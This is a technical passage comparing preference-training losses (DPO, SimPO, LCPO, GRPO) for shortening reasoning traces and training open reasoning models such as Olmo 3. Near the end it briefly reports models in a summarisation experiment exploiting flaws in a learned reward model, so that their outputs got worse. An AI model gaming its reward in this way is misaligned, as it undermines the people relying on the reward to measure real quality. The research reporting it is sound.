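| Shift per token, in nats | DPO's weight (β = 0.1) | SimPO's weight (β = 2, γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 0.0025 | 0.007 | 0.73 |
| 0.75 | practically 0 | 0.12 |

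DPO almost stops training on the pair once token probabilities have changed by a quarter of a percent. SimPO's weight on the pair falls to 0.12 only when a typical chosen token is 4.5 times as probable as a typical rejected one, which is unlikely for two fluent traces from the same model. SimPO's loss therefore hardly flattens at these settings, so the learning rate and the number of updates determine how much the model changes.

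Early flattening is not necessarily a fault. A model may need to change only a few decisions to stop double-checking its work. Shifting ten such decisions by 2 nats each, five in each trace, adds 20 nats to DPO's margin, enough to cut the weight to 0.12. The same change moves SimPO's lead by only 0.002, so SimPO keeps updating the model after its behaviour has already changed a good deal.

The losses also weight each token differently. At the start of training, DPO multiplies every token's gradient by β × 0.5 = 0.05, regardless of answer length. SimPO's multiplier is about 0.015 for a 100-token answer and 0.00015 for a 10,000-token one. An adaptive optimiser largely removes the difference in overall scale, but it doesn't change the relative weights of pairs in the same batch. Under DPO, a 10,000-token trace can have up to 100 times the influence of a 100-token answer.

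A smaller β partly solves DPO's problem with long traces. For the same shift per token, a 10,000-token trace at β = 0.001 gives the same scaled margin as a 100-token answer at β = 0.1. But one β cannot suit both lengths. DPO can still be useful on long traces. *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) applied DPO and a less length-sensitive variant to a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and reports an average improvement of about 3.3%. The gain on Arena-Hard, the chat test, was 10.1%, so the gain on mathematics was probably smaller than the average.

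### Unequal and truncated traces

Suppose the chosen trace has 2,000 tokens and the rejected one 10,000, and the log-probability of every token in both falls by 0.001 nats. The total falls by 2 nats for the chosen trace and 10 for the rejected one. DPO's margin grows by 8 nats, and its loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37, although the model has learned nothing about the difference between the traces. SimPO's two averages fall equally, so its loss stays the same.

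When the chosen answer is the shorter one, DPO can thus lower its loss by making all text slightly less likely. SimPO is partly protected from this because, in these pairs, it pushes the probability of a shared opening up on balance.

Developers often truncate traces to fit them into memory. Suppose they cut the pair above at 4,000 tokens, and training raises the log-probability of each chosen token by 0.001 nats and lowers that of each rejected token by the same amount. DPO's margin is then 6 instead of 12, so truncation weakens the signal, and it also removes part of the length imbalance. SimPO's lead is 0.002 either way, but the gradient on each remaining rejected token is 2.5 times as large because SimPO divides by 4,000 instead of 10,000. If the limit cuts both traces, they have the same length, and dividing by length only changes the effective β.

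Truncating a trace removes information that neither DPO nor SimPO can recover. When a pair contrasts a correct solution with an incorrect one, the mistake may come after the cut. When a pair is meant to teach brevity, cutting the long trace does limited harm, because the pair still shows one trace ending where the other continues. Cutting the short trace is worse, because it removes the ending the model is meant to learn.

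### Preferring the shortest correct solution

Reasoning models often keep checking an answer long after they have found it. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls this overthinking. In its example, QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, used 901 tokens to answer 2 + 3 and wrote 13 solutions with only seven different approaches. Across three mathematics tests, when QwQ or DeepSeek-R1 reached a correct answer, its first solution already had it more than 92% of the time.

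To shorten QwQ's traces, they sampled ten solutions to each problem in a training set and discarded the incorrect ones. The shortest correct solution became the chosen answer and the longest became the rejected one, with averages of 1,051 and 2,259 tokens. They trained DPO and SimPO on the same pairs, and SFT on the chosen solutions alone. The results on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, were:

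| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 2,408 | – |
| SFT | 93.2% | 2,360 | 2% |
| DPO | 94.0% | 1,930 | 20% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 91.6% | 2,016 | 16% |
| SimPO | 92.4% | 1,872 | 22% |

Chen and colleagues called SimPO the best method and used it for everything that followed, but their table gives little support for that choice. SimPO's answers were 3% shorter than DPO's, but DPO got eight more problems right. That accuracy gap is about one standard error, so the result is best read as a tie.

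Editing the chosen answers affected length much more than the choice between SimPO and DPO. Chen and colleagues cut each chosen answer after its first correct solution, or after the second to preserve some checking. With SimPO, cutting after the first solution reduced the average to 1,016 tokens at 91.0% accuracy, and cutting after the second reduced it to 1,331 tokens at 92.8%. Cutting after the second solution saved 541 more tokens than training on the unedited pairs, which is more than nine times the gap between SimPO and DPO.

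The version with one check used 45% fewer tokens on MATH-500. The paper's headline figure for that test is 48.6%, but that number matches its results on ASDIV, a set of elementary-school problems. On AIME 2024, the model used 46% fewer tokens and solved 13 of the 30 problems instead of 14.

### A comparison that favours DPO

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on traces from its larger R1 model. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 1,389 problems and kept the 988 problems that the model solved every time. The shortest solution to each problem was again the chosen answer, and the longest was the rejected one. They trained each method for 50 updates on only 400 pairs.

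| Training | Learning rate | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.2% | 4,223 | 91.8% | 1,677 |
| SFT | 10⁻⁵ | 91.0% | 3,844 | 89.4% | 805 |
| DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 92.0% | 2,823 | 92.8% | 1,059 |
| SimPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 91.8% | 3,750 | 92.9% | 1,687 |
| SimPER | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 91.8% | 3,832 | 92.2% | 1,629 |
| ORPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 91.2% | 3,137 | 91.4% | 988 |
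| LCPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 91.4% | 2,033 | 93.0% | 796 |

DPO saved 33% of tokens on MATH-500 and SimPO 11%, with almost equal accuracy. On GSM8K, SimPO saved no tokens. The team's own method, length controlled preference optimisation (LCPO), saved about half the tokens on both tests.

Unequal learning rates undermine the comparison. SimPO and SimPER, the two preference methods that barely shortened the traces, used a rate ten times lower than the other three. Fifty updates at that rate may have been too few. Hong and colleagues also limited the context to 2,300 tokens, although the chosen solutions averaged 2,232. If their software cut longer traces instead of dropping them, many chosen solutions would have lost their endings, but that would have affected every method.

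In their explanation, each pairwise loss stops training once the argument of σ is large, say 5, where σ is about 0.993. For DPO at β = 0.1, the chosen answer's lead must grow by 5/β = 50 nats in total, which requires a shift of 0.011 nats per token across two traces of 2,300 tokens each. For SimPO at β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the lead in average log-probability must reach (γ + 5)/β = 2.75 nats, so typical chosen tokens must be 16 times as probable as rejected ones. Hong and colleagues conclude that both methods depend heavily on their settings and can be unstable when training data are scarce. They also suggest that SimPO's averaging could make it converge better on long texts, which is the opposite of what they observed.

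They blame the SFT loss for SFT's weak results and for ORPO doing worse than LCPO, because this loss pulls the model towards copying particular solutions. In their argument about SFT, they mistakenly require the probability of a whole 1,000-token answer to exceed 0.993. The formula applies that threshold to the typical probability of one token. Their case against ORPO's SFT term has better support, because ORPO's results approached LCPO's when they gave the preference term more weight.

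LCPO is ORPO without the SFT term, so it only compares the odds of the two answers. Like SimPO, it has no reference model and normalises for length. If the typical token probability is 0.75 in both traces, a small change in average log-probability changes the log-odds four times as much, so LCPO acts much like SimPO with β = 4 and γ = 0. The tenfold difference in learning rate is therefore a more likely reason for the gap between 52% and 11% than the difference in formula.

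The training data mattered within this study too. When Hong and colleagues trained LCPO on problems the model never solved, it cut token use on MATH-500 by 26% instead of 52%. Accuracy stayed at 92.0%, even though every chosen solution in that set was wrong.

Other results do not settle how the methods rank. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ChainPrune*, compared DPO, SimPO and DPO with an SFT term on pairs that favour fewer steps as well as fewer tokens. They preferred DPO with the SFT term, which cut token use by 28% without lowering accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, however, adding an SFT term made DPO's answers longer and less accurate. *Less is More Tokens* (2025) describes DPO as improving accuracy while saving few tokens, and SFT as shortening the traces but lowering accuracy.

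### NovaSky's recipe

The best-known model whose reasoning traces were shortened with SimPO is Sky-T1-32B-Flash, from the NovaSky team at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Think Less, Achieve More*, Griggs, Cao and colleagues (2025) started from the team's earlier reasoning model, sampled eight solutions to each of 12,000 mathematics problems, and paired the shortest correct solution for each with the longest.

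Training on these pairs shortened the answers but lowered accuracy on the hardest mathematics and programming problems. The team repaired this through the data. They added 1,000 pairs in which a longer correct solution beats a short incorrect one, which restored accuracy in mathematics, and 500 programming pairs, which did the same for code. They also had another model trim each chosen mathematics solution to its first correct solution plus one more. NovaSky lists these results for the finished model:

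| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.6% | 88.6% | 2,124 | 1,417 |
| AIME 2024 | 43.3% | 43.3% | 6,881 | 4,365 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 56.8% | 56.6% | 3,503 | 2,148 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard (programming) | 17.9% | 17.9% | 14,564 | 6,199 |

Griggs and colleagues chose SimPO because its length normalisation leads to shorter answers than DPO's and because training without a reference model takes fewer computing resources. They tested the first reason directly by running DPO on the same pairs. However, they found SimPO sensitive to its learning rate, β and γ, and describe a search over these settings but no such search for DPO.

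Using SimPO instead of DPO saved little money. The whole recipe cost about $275, including $60 for preference training and $190 for sampling solutions. If DPO takes a quarter more time than SimPO, as the timings in the SimPO paper imply, it would have added about $15.

### One loss, very different pairs

Instead of always preferring the shorter solution, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAST*, gave each problem a length budget:

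budget = p · (average length of correct solutions) + (1 − p) · 4,096

Here p is the share of 20 attempts that were correct, and 4,096 tokens was the limit for each attempt. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time in 1,000 tokens on average gets a budget of about 1,310 tokens. One that it solves 20% of the time in 3,000 tokens gets about 3,877.

A score combines correctness with distance from the budget. Roughly nine-tenths of the resulting pairs prefer a shorter correct solution to a longer correct one. The rest contain two incorrect solutions and prefer the longer, to encourage the model to keep trying on hard problems. Shen and colleagues chose SimPO because they considered it more sensitive in controlling length, but they did not train with DPO. Their experiments do show how much the pairs matter when the loss is always SimPO. These are the results for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter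 distilled model:

| Pairs used with SimPO | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 94.4% | 3,782 | 73.3% | 10,955 |
| Shortest correct over longest correct | 89.0% | 1,107 | 36.7% | 2,580 |
| Ranked with a simple length penalty | 90.6% | 1,190 | 43.3% | 2,748 |
| Ranked by budget (DAST) | 95.8% | 2,044 | 76.7% | 7,023 |

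Always preferring the shortest solution halved accuracy on AIME, while the budget-based pairs preserved it. The difference is 12 of 30 problems, too large for chance alone to explain. Budget-based pairs don't require SimPO; *Think in Blocks* (2025) used DPO with pairs built on the same principle.

The smaller model's results are less convincing. Its AIME score rose from 60% to 70%, a gain of three problems, with only one attempt per problem. Hong and colleagues later tested the released model with 16 attempts per problem. It scored 50.8%, against 51.5% for the original, and used 15% more tokens. On MATH-500 it used 16% fewer tokens, close to the 18% reduction that Shen and colleagues reported.

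Shen and colleagues' results with their simplest pairs also help to explain why SimPO did poorly in the pruning study by Hong and colleagues. Both teams used SimPO to train the same 7-billion-parameter model to prefer its shortest correct solutions. Hong and colleagues' model used 11% fewer tokens on MATH-500. Shen and colleagues trained for longer, with a learning rate ten times higher, and their model used 53% fewer tokens but lost 3.4 points of accuracy. The learning rate and length of training affect how much SimPO shortens a model's reasoning at least as much as the loss itself does.

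### Is it the missing reference model or the length normalisation?

DPO can also normalise for length, which gives it SimPO's scaling on long traces while keeping the reference model. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, averages DPO's log-ratio over the tokens and uses β = 5. The 0.001-nat shift then moves the score of a 10,000-token trace by 0.005, close to SimPO's 0.002. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) reports that this form of DPO gives more concise answers and more stable training.

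Beyond that, the reference model's effect depends on β. Suppose the starting model gives the chosen trace an average log-probability of −0.30 per token and the rejected one −0.35. Length-normalised DPO subtracts this starting lead of 0.05, while SimPO keeps it. At β = 2, the lead adds only 0.1 to the scaled difference, so the two losses treat the pair almost identically apart from γ. A model's own correct solutions probably have similar averages, so this would be the usual case when shortening traces.

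Shen and colleagues, however, used β = 200 and γ = 1. For a 2,000-token trace, that β gives each token the same multiplier as DPO's original β of 0.1, so the loss flattens early, as it does in DPO. But the starting lead of 0.05 now adds 10 to the scaled difference, which reduces SimPO's weight for the pair to about 0.0001. The model therefore learns almost nothing from that pair, while a pair with the opposite starting difference gets nearly the full weight. A reference model would remove both effects.

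In the pruning study, LCPO shortened reasoning the most of any method and SimPER the least of the preference methods. Both normalise for length and use no reference model, so neither property guarantees shorter reasoning. None of the shortening experiments above included length-normalised DPO, so there is no direct evidence that SimPO is better for this purpose because it lacks a reference model.

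### Comparing parts of a trace

Some researchers reduce the length problem by comparing only the part of a trace where two solutions diverge. In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for places where a model drops one line of thought and starts another. They make the model continue the abandoned line without switching. If it reaches the right answer, they use that continuation as the chosen text and the original continuation as the rejected text. Training on these pairs with SimPO's loss cut token use by an average of 19% to 35% across four models and raised average accuracy by 2 to 4 points. Peng and colleagues compared the method with the untrained models and with techniques that act during generation, so the gain is little evidence of how SimPO compares with DPO.

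Lin (2025), in *MDPO*, applied SimPO's loss to whole solutions, to continuations from the point where reasoning starts to go wrong, and to single steps with calculation errors. Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 54.2% |
| DPO | 81.9% | 54.6% |
| SimPO | 82.1% | 54.9% |
| SimPO's loss on all three kinds of pair | 83.4% | 56.5% |

Lin attributes SimPO's lead over DPO to its more direct reward, but leads of 0.2 and 0.3 points are well within sampling error. A separate run with SimPO's loss on whole solutions scored 82.5% on GSM8K, which is further from the SimPO score in the table than DPO's score is. The finer pairs gave a larger gain, but Lin never trained DPO on them, so we can't tell whether that gain depends on SimPO's loss.

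## What do developers of reasoning models use now that reinforcement learning is common?

Many developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as the final stage of training a reasoning model, so DPO and SimPO have a smaller role. The leading closed laboratories seldom publish their training methods, so most of the evidence comes from open models. Developers of some open models still use offline preference training, but not always plain DPO or SimPO.

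### Why Olmo 3 Think includes DPO

Olmo 3 Think has the best-documented recipe. Ettinger and colleagues trained it with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples, with traces written mainly by two older reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. After that, imitating the newer Qwen3 32B made the model worse, but preferring the same Qwen3 answers to those of a far weaker model made it better. The results for a development version with 7 billion parameters were:

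| Training | Average of ten tests | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.3 | 71.0% | 58.8% | 67.0% |
| More SFT, on Qwen3 32B's answers | 64.5 | 61.0% | 52.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO, Qwen3 32B's answers over Qwen3 0.6B's | 72.9 | 75.7% | 66.3% | 72.6% |

The delta learning hypothesis predicts this pattern. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the further SFT failed because the Qwen3 answers were weaker than the examples the model had already seen. That is hard to reconcile with Qwen3 32B's average of 83.2 on the same ten tests, 13 points above the model in training. A stronger model can still write traces that are worse to train on, and the unfamiliar style or the training settings may also have contributed to the failure. The chosen answers were better on average than the model's own, so the model was not learning from pairs in which both answers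 were weak.

The developers had a practical reason to pair a large model with a small one. The usual method is to have a judge rate answers from many models, but few reasoning models publish their full traces. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the related model that answers directly, they could use a judge. Their first attempt, with a newer judge and newer models, did no better than an older dataset and sometimes did worse. They suspected that nearly all the answers were good, which left little contrast within a pair. The judged pairs became useful once the developers included answers from weak models in every set and always used the worst answer as the rejected one.

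### A loss between DPO and SimPO

Olmo 3 uses length-normalised DPO, as Tülu 3 did:

loss = −log σ( (β / |y_c|) · log(π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − (β / |y_r|) · log(π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)) )

Unlike SimPO, it has a reference model and no target margin γ. Ettinger and colleagues set β to 5.

At that value, the loss hardly flattens on long traces, so something else has to stop the training in time. For the pair of 10,000-token traces considered earlier, a shift of 0.001 nats per token was enough to cut ordinary DPO's weight to 0.12. With the Olmo 3 loss, the same reduction takes a shift of 0.2 nats per token, 200 times as much. The team used very low learning rates and made a single pass through the data. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 150,000 pairs at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, and the 32-billion-parameter model on 200,000 pairs at 7 × 10⁻⁸. The team also tuned the number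 of pairs, because scores rose with more pairs up to a point that depended on the task, then fell.

Preference training limited sequences to 16,000 tokens for the smaller model and 8,000 for the larger one. Answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens during the later RL stage, so some preference traces were probably too long to fit. The larger model may have learned less from its longest traces than the smaller one did.

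### What each stage added

The finished models scored as follows after each stage. For the larger model, "RL" is the original release after 750 steps, and "longer RL" is Olmo 3.1, which continued to 2,300 steps.

| Test | 32B: SFT | DPO | RL | Longer RL | 7B: SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
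| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 | 37.8 | 40.5 | 45.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |

DPO produced most of the programming gains at both model sizes. It also raised the larger model's AIME 2025 score by 4.5 points, more than the first 750 steps of RL did, but extending the RL run added another 5.6. RL helped more than DPO on OMEGA, whose training problems were in the RL data, and on instruction following, which DPO had made slightly worse. DPO also lowered the smaller model's MATH score by two points, which RL recovered.

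RL mattered more for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct, the model that answers directly. It scored 8.2% on AIME 2025 after SFT, 23.3% after DPO and 57.9% after RL.

RL's gains take much more compute than DPO's because the model must generate new answers throughout RL training. In one typical run, the part of the system that updates the model worked for only 125 of the 1,000 seconds in each step. The RL run for the 7-billion-parameter Think model took about 15 days on nine machines, although better software later cut this to six days. The DPO stage for the same model ran on four machines.

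### Does DPO give reinforcement learning a better start?

A good result after DPO would matter little if RL reached the same place without it. To check this, Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of RL on the 7-billion-parameter model, starting once from the SFT checkpoint and once from the DPO checkpoint:

| Training | Average of ten tests | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
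|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 69.6 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 45.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 74.6 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 48.6 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RL | 71.9 | 70.0 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RL | 74.1 | 73.2 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 50.2 | 82.3 |

The checkpoint trained with DPO was 2.6 points ahead of the one without it before RL and 2.2 points ahead afterwards, so RL did not erase the benefit. DPO without RL scored slightly higher than RL without DPO. About a third of the final lead comes from GPQA, the noisiest test in the suite, but the lead would still be 1.6 points without it.

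The DPO checkpoint's advantage after RL varied by task. On OMEGA, both checkpoints reached about the same score. On AIME 2025, the SFT checkpoint nearly caught up. On chat, which RL improved little, the DPO checkpoint kept its advantage. Ettinger and colleagues write that the SFT checkpoint never overtook the DPO checkpoint, although in their table it is half a point ahead on IFEval, a difference too small to be meaningful.

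After DPO, RL raised the average mainly by improving instruction following and general knowledge. The average of the two AIME tests and the two programming tests fell slightly, from 76.0 to 75.2. These are single runs. The finished 7-billion-parameter model also did a little better than this one on LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025. Longer RL might have closed the gap between the two starting points, because the larger model gained a lot from its extra steps.

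DPO made the model's choice of tokens less varied. This could have hurt the RL stage that followed, since RL learns only from problems on which some attempts succeed and others fail. But when the team gave each model up to 32 attempts at an AIME problem, the DPO model was more likely than the SFT model to solve it at least once. DPO had therefore done more than make the model consistent on problems it could already solve.

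The experiment did not include SimPO. None of the studies cited here runs RL from both a DPO and a SimPO checkpoint, so it is unknown whether a difference between the two would remain after RL.

### Other published recipes

The South Korean company LG trained EXAONE Deep, a family of reasoning models, in the same three stages but used a reference-free loss for the second. This loss was SimPER, a relative of SimPO with no hyperparameters to tune. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of such recipes, reports that LG used 1.6 million examples for SFT, 20,000 for preference training and 10,000 for RL.

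Some evidence suggests that SimPER harms mathematical performance less than DPO does. *SimPER* (2025) reports a GSM8K score of 33.0% for the Mistral Base model, between the scores given earlier for DPO (21.8%) and KTO (38.5%). But this was a small, older model. According to the survey, the developers of EXAONE Deep gave no details of what the preference stage added. Their recipe therefore shows that a reference-free loss can be part of training a successful reasoning model, but it doesn't show that such a loss works better than DPO for that purpose.

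LG has kept preference training in its later models. *EXAONE 4.0* combines a new RL algorithm with two stages of preference training. *K-EXAONE Technical Report*, which describes a model with 236 billion parameters, lists preference learning alongside SFT and RLVR.

The survey also describes a recipe in which SFT ended with 3,000 especially hard problems and was followed by DPO. The chosen answers were correct traces from DeepSeek-R1, and the rejected ones were the model's own wrong attempts. Pairs like these train the model against mistakes it makes itself, whereas a rejected answer from a tiny model may contain errors the trained model would never make.

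Some developers skip RL. Ettinger and colleagues list SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, as having used SFT and DPO but no RL. More recently, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, trained Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to use a logic solver, a program that decides whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. The models translate a problem into constraints, run the solver, correct their own errors and then answer. The researchers first applied SFT to traces that reached the right answer with meaningful use of the solver, then applied DPO to pairs in which such a trace is preferred over one that failed or barely used the solver.

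They tested each model four times on 7,254 problems. The share of problems that a model solved on all four attempts was:

| Model | Before training | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 64.1% | 89.2% | 91.7% |
| 9B | 85.8% | 92.3% | 93.4% |
| 27B | 97.7% | 97.1% | 98.6% |

SFT produced most of the gain for the two smaller models, and DPO added one to three points at each size. DPO also cut the tokens per attempt by 7% for the smallest model and 14% for the largest, compared with SFT alone.

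Part of DPO's gain came from training for longer. On 1,000 harder problems, Ganguly and colleagues replaced the 4-billion-parameter model's DPO stage with more SFT, using the same amount of computation. The share of problems solved on all four attempts rose from 40.9% to 43.9% with DPO and to 44.0% with more SFT. Average accuracy was 1.2 points higher with DPO, about one standard error of a single score. Unlike in Olmo 3, more SFT still helped, and DPO had little advantage over it. Whether a preference stage is worth adding seems to depend on how much the model can still gain from SFT.

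Ettinger and colleagues also trained a model with RL directly from the base model, and they cite OpenThoughts3 and s1 as reasoning projects that used only SFT.

| Model or project | SFT | Preference training | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | Yes | Length-normalised DPO | Yes |
| EXAONE Deep | Yes | SimPER | Yes |
| SmolLM3 | Yes | DPO | No |
| Sequent-Prover | Yes | DPO | No |
| OpenThoughts3, s1 | Yes | No | No |
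| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | No | No | Yes |

### How GRPO works

Olmo 3 and EXAONE Deep both use variants of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL algorithm from 2024. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. GRPO then computes an *advantage* for each answer:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

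Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Clipping limits how much one batch of answers can change any token's probability. PPO, the older algorithm, usually trains a second network to predict how well the model will do, while GRPO uses the group's average.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* explains this by the standard deviation, which sets the size of the update, so the model learns most from a group split evenly between right and wrong answers.

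### Is GRPO a form of DPO?

In the example, the positive advantages add up to 6.9 and the negative ones to −6.9. This balance holds for any group with both kinds of answer, and it lets one write the GRPO update as a comparison. If m answers in a group of G are correct and n are wrong, and one ignores clipping and differences in length, the update follows

(√(m · n) / G) · [ average of ∇ log π over correct answers − average of ∇ log π over wrong answers ]

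For a single pair of answers, DPO's update has the same form as GRPO's: the chosen answer's gradient minus the rejected one's, times a positive weight. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves this equivalence under simplifying conditions, but the equivalence covers only the direction of each pair's update. DPO's weight shrinks as the policy moves away from the reference model in favour of the chosen answer, whereas GRPO's depends on how many answers in the current group are correct.

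Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) used the same resemblance in *It Takes Two* to argue that GRPO can work with smaller groups. Developers usually sample large groups to get a precise average reward, but if GRPO works by contrasting right and wrong answers, a group needs only one of each. With two answers per problem, the advantages are +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, or zero for both if the results agree, which amounts to DPO on newly generated pairs. In their experiments, GRPO with two answers per problem kept 98.1% of the performance of GRPO with 16, while generating an eighth as many answers and taking 21% of the time.

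They attribute the success of small groups to the similarity of the two answers. The same model wrote both for the same problem, so their gradients share much of their random variation, and subtracting one from the other removes that shared part. If the correlation between the gradients is 0.8, subtracting the right multiple of one removes 64% of the variance. Similar gradients also cause likelihood displacement in offline DPO. In online training, however, the model soon writes new answers, so if correct solutions have become rarer, the next batch contains fewer of them and training can respond.

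Two answers are often too few for hard problems. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, two attempts give one correct and one incorrect answer in only 9.5% of cases, while a group of 16 includes at least one correct answer in 56%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends pairs mainly for problems that the model solves 30% to 70% of the time.

### How much does fresh data matter?

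If GRPO and DPO change a model in similar ways, most of GRPO's advantage over ordinary DPO may come from using answers the model has just written. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. The model wrote several answers to each mathematics problem, and a program checked them. For DPO, the team paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one.

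They varied how often the copy of the model that writes the answers received the latest parameters, from never (offline) to after every update (online). They call the settings in between *semi-online*. The results were:

| Training | Copy updated | MATH-500 | NuminaMath test | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
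| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Training on fresh answers added about five points on MATH-500 and three on the NuminaMath test, while online DPO and GRPO differed by less than a point on all three tests. Even the slowest semi-online schedule matched fully online training, so a developer can generate answers for 100 updates at once and in parallel. The experiment covers only one starting model, an ordinary chat model that writes fairly short solutions. The results are consistent with Li's finding that an online method beat all the offline preference losses at 1.5 billion parameters.

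Pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one, combining the DPO and GRPO losses, and adding an SFT term for the chosen answer all made no difference in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. The SFT term had helped Pang and colleagues a great deal on Llama 2. It helps by keeping the chosen answers from losing probability, which they hardly did in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments.

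The type of problem mattered far more than the loss. Online DPO on chat prompts, with a reward model as the judge, lowered the MATH-500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on mathematics first and chat second gave 33.3%, while the reverse order gave 54.7%. Mixing both in one run gave 57.3%, close to the score from mathematics alone, and raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 32.0% to 65.6%. A chat-focused preference stage after mathematical training can therefore undo the gains from it, even when the data are fresh.

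This comparison did not include SimPO. Its loss could be computed on the same fresh pairs, but SimPO has no reference model, and the lack of one may matter more in online training than offline.

### SimPO's link to reinforcement learning

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show what kind of RL corresponds to SimPO. They start from DPO's objective but replace the penalty for drift with a bonus for *entropy*, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability:

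maximise: average of r(x, y) − α · log π(y | x)

The average runs over the policy's own answers, and α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy is

π*(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x)

This is DPO's solution without the reference model. Solving for the reward and inserting it into the Bradley–Terry model cancels Z(x), as before, and leaves

loss = −log σ( α · log π(y_c | x) − α · log π(y_r | x) )

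That is SimPO without its length normalisation and margin. Çağatan and Akgün add both afterwards and stress that neither follows from the derivation. Length normalisation accounts for most of SimPO's success on chat tests, so the theory explains less of SimPO than DPO's theory explains of DPO.

In the earlier example with two answers, DPO's penalty at β = 5 kept the right answer's probability at 0.23, close to where it began. With an entropy bonus at α = 5, the best policy gives that answer a probability of 0.55, wherever the model began. A stronger bonus pushes the policy towards giving every answer the same probability. With two answers that means 50% each, but nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, so a policy that gave them all the same probability would almost always produce gibberish.

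### What happens online without a reference model?

Çağatan and Akgün then used the entropy bonus in online training. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. A learned reward model scored the summaries during training, and GPT-4o-mini judged the results. They divided the entropy bonus by length, as SimPO does, so that the model could not increase its bonus just by writing longer summaries.

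At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which worked well with the usual penalty, all three models *overoptimised*: they exploited flaws in the reward model, and their summaries actually got worse. At 10⁻⁷, training was stable for the smallest and largest models. The smallest beat its SFT version, but it did equally well with the bonus set to zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its SFT version, even at half that rate.

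They argue that a penalty for drift pulls the policy back because it grows as the policy moves away. An entropy bonus can push a drifting policy further, because it grows as the policy's own answers become less likely. Rewarding low entropy instead prevented the failure in the smallest model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one, where much tighter clipping did not help either. They ran each setting only once, so the odd result that only the middle size failed at the lower rate may be chance.

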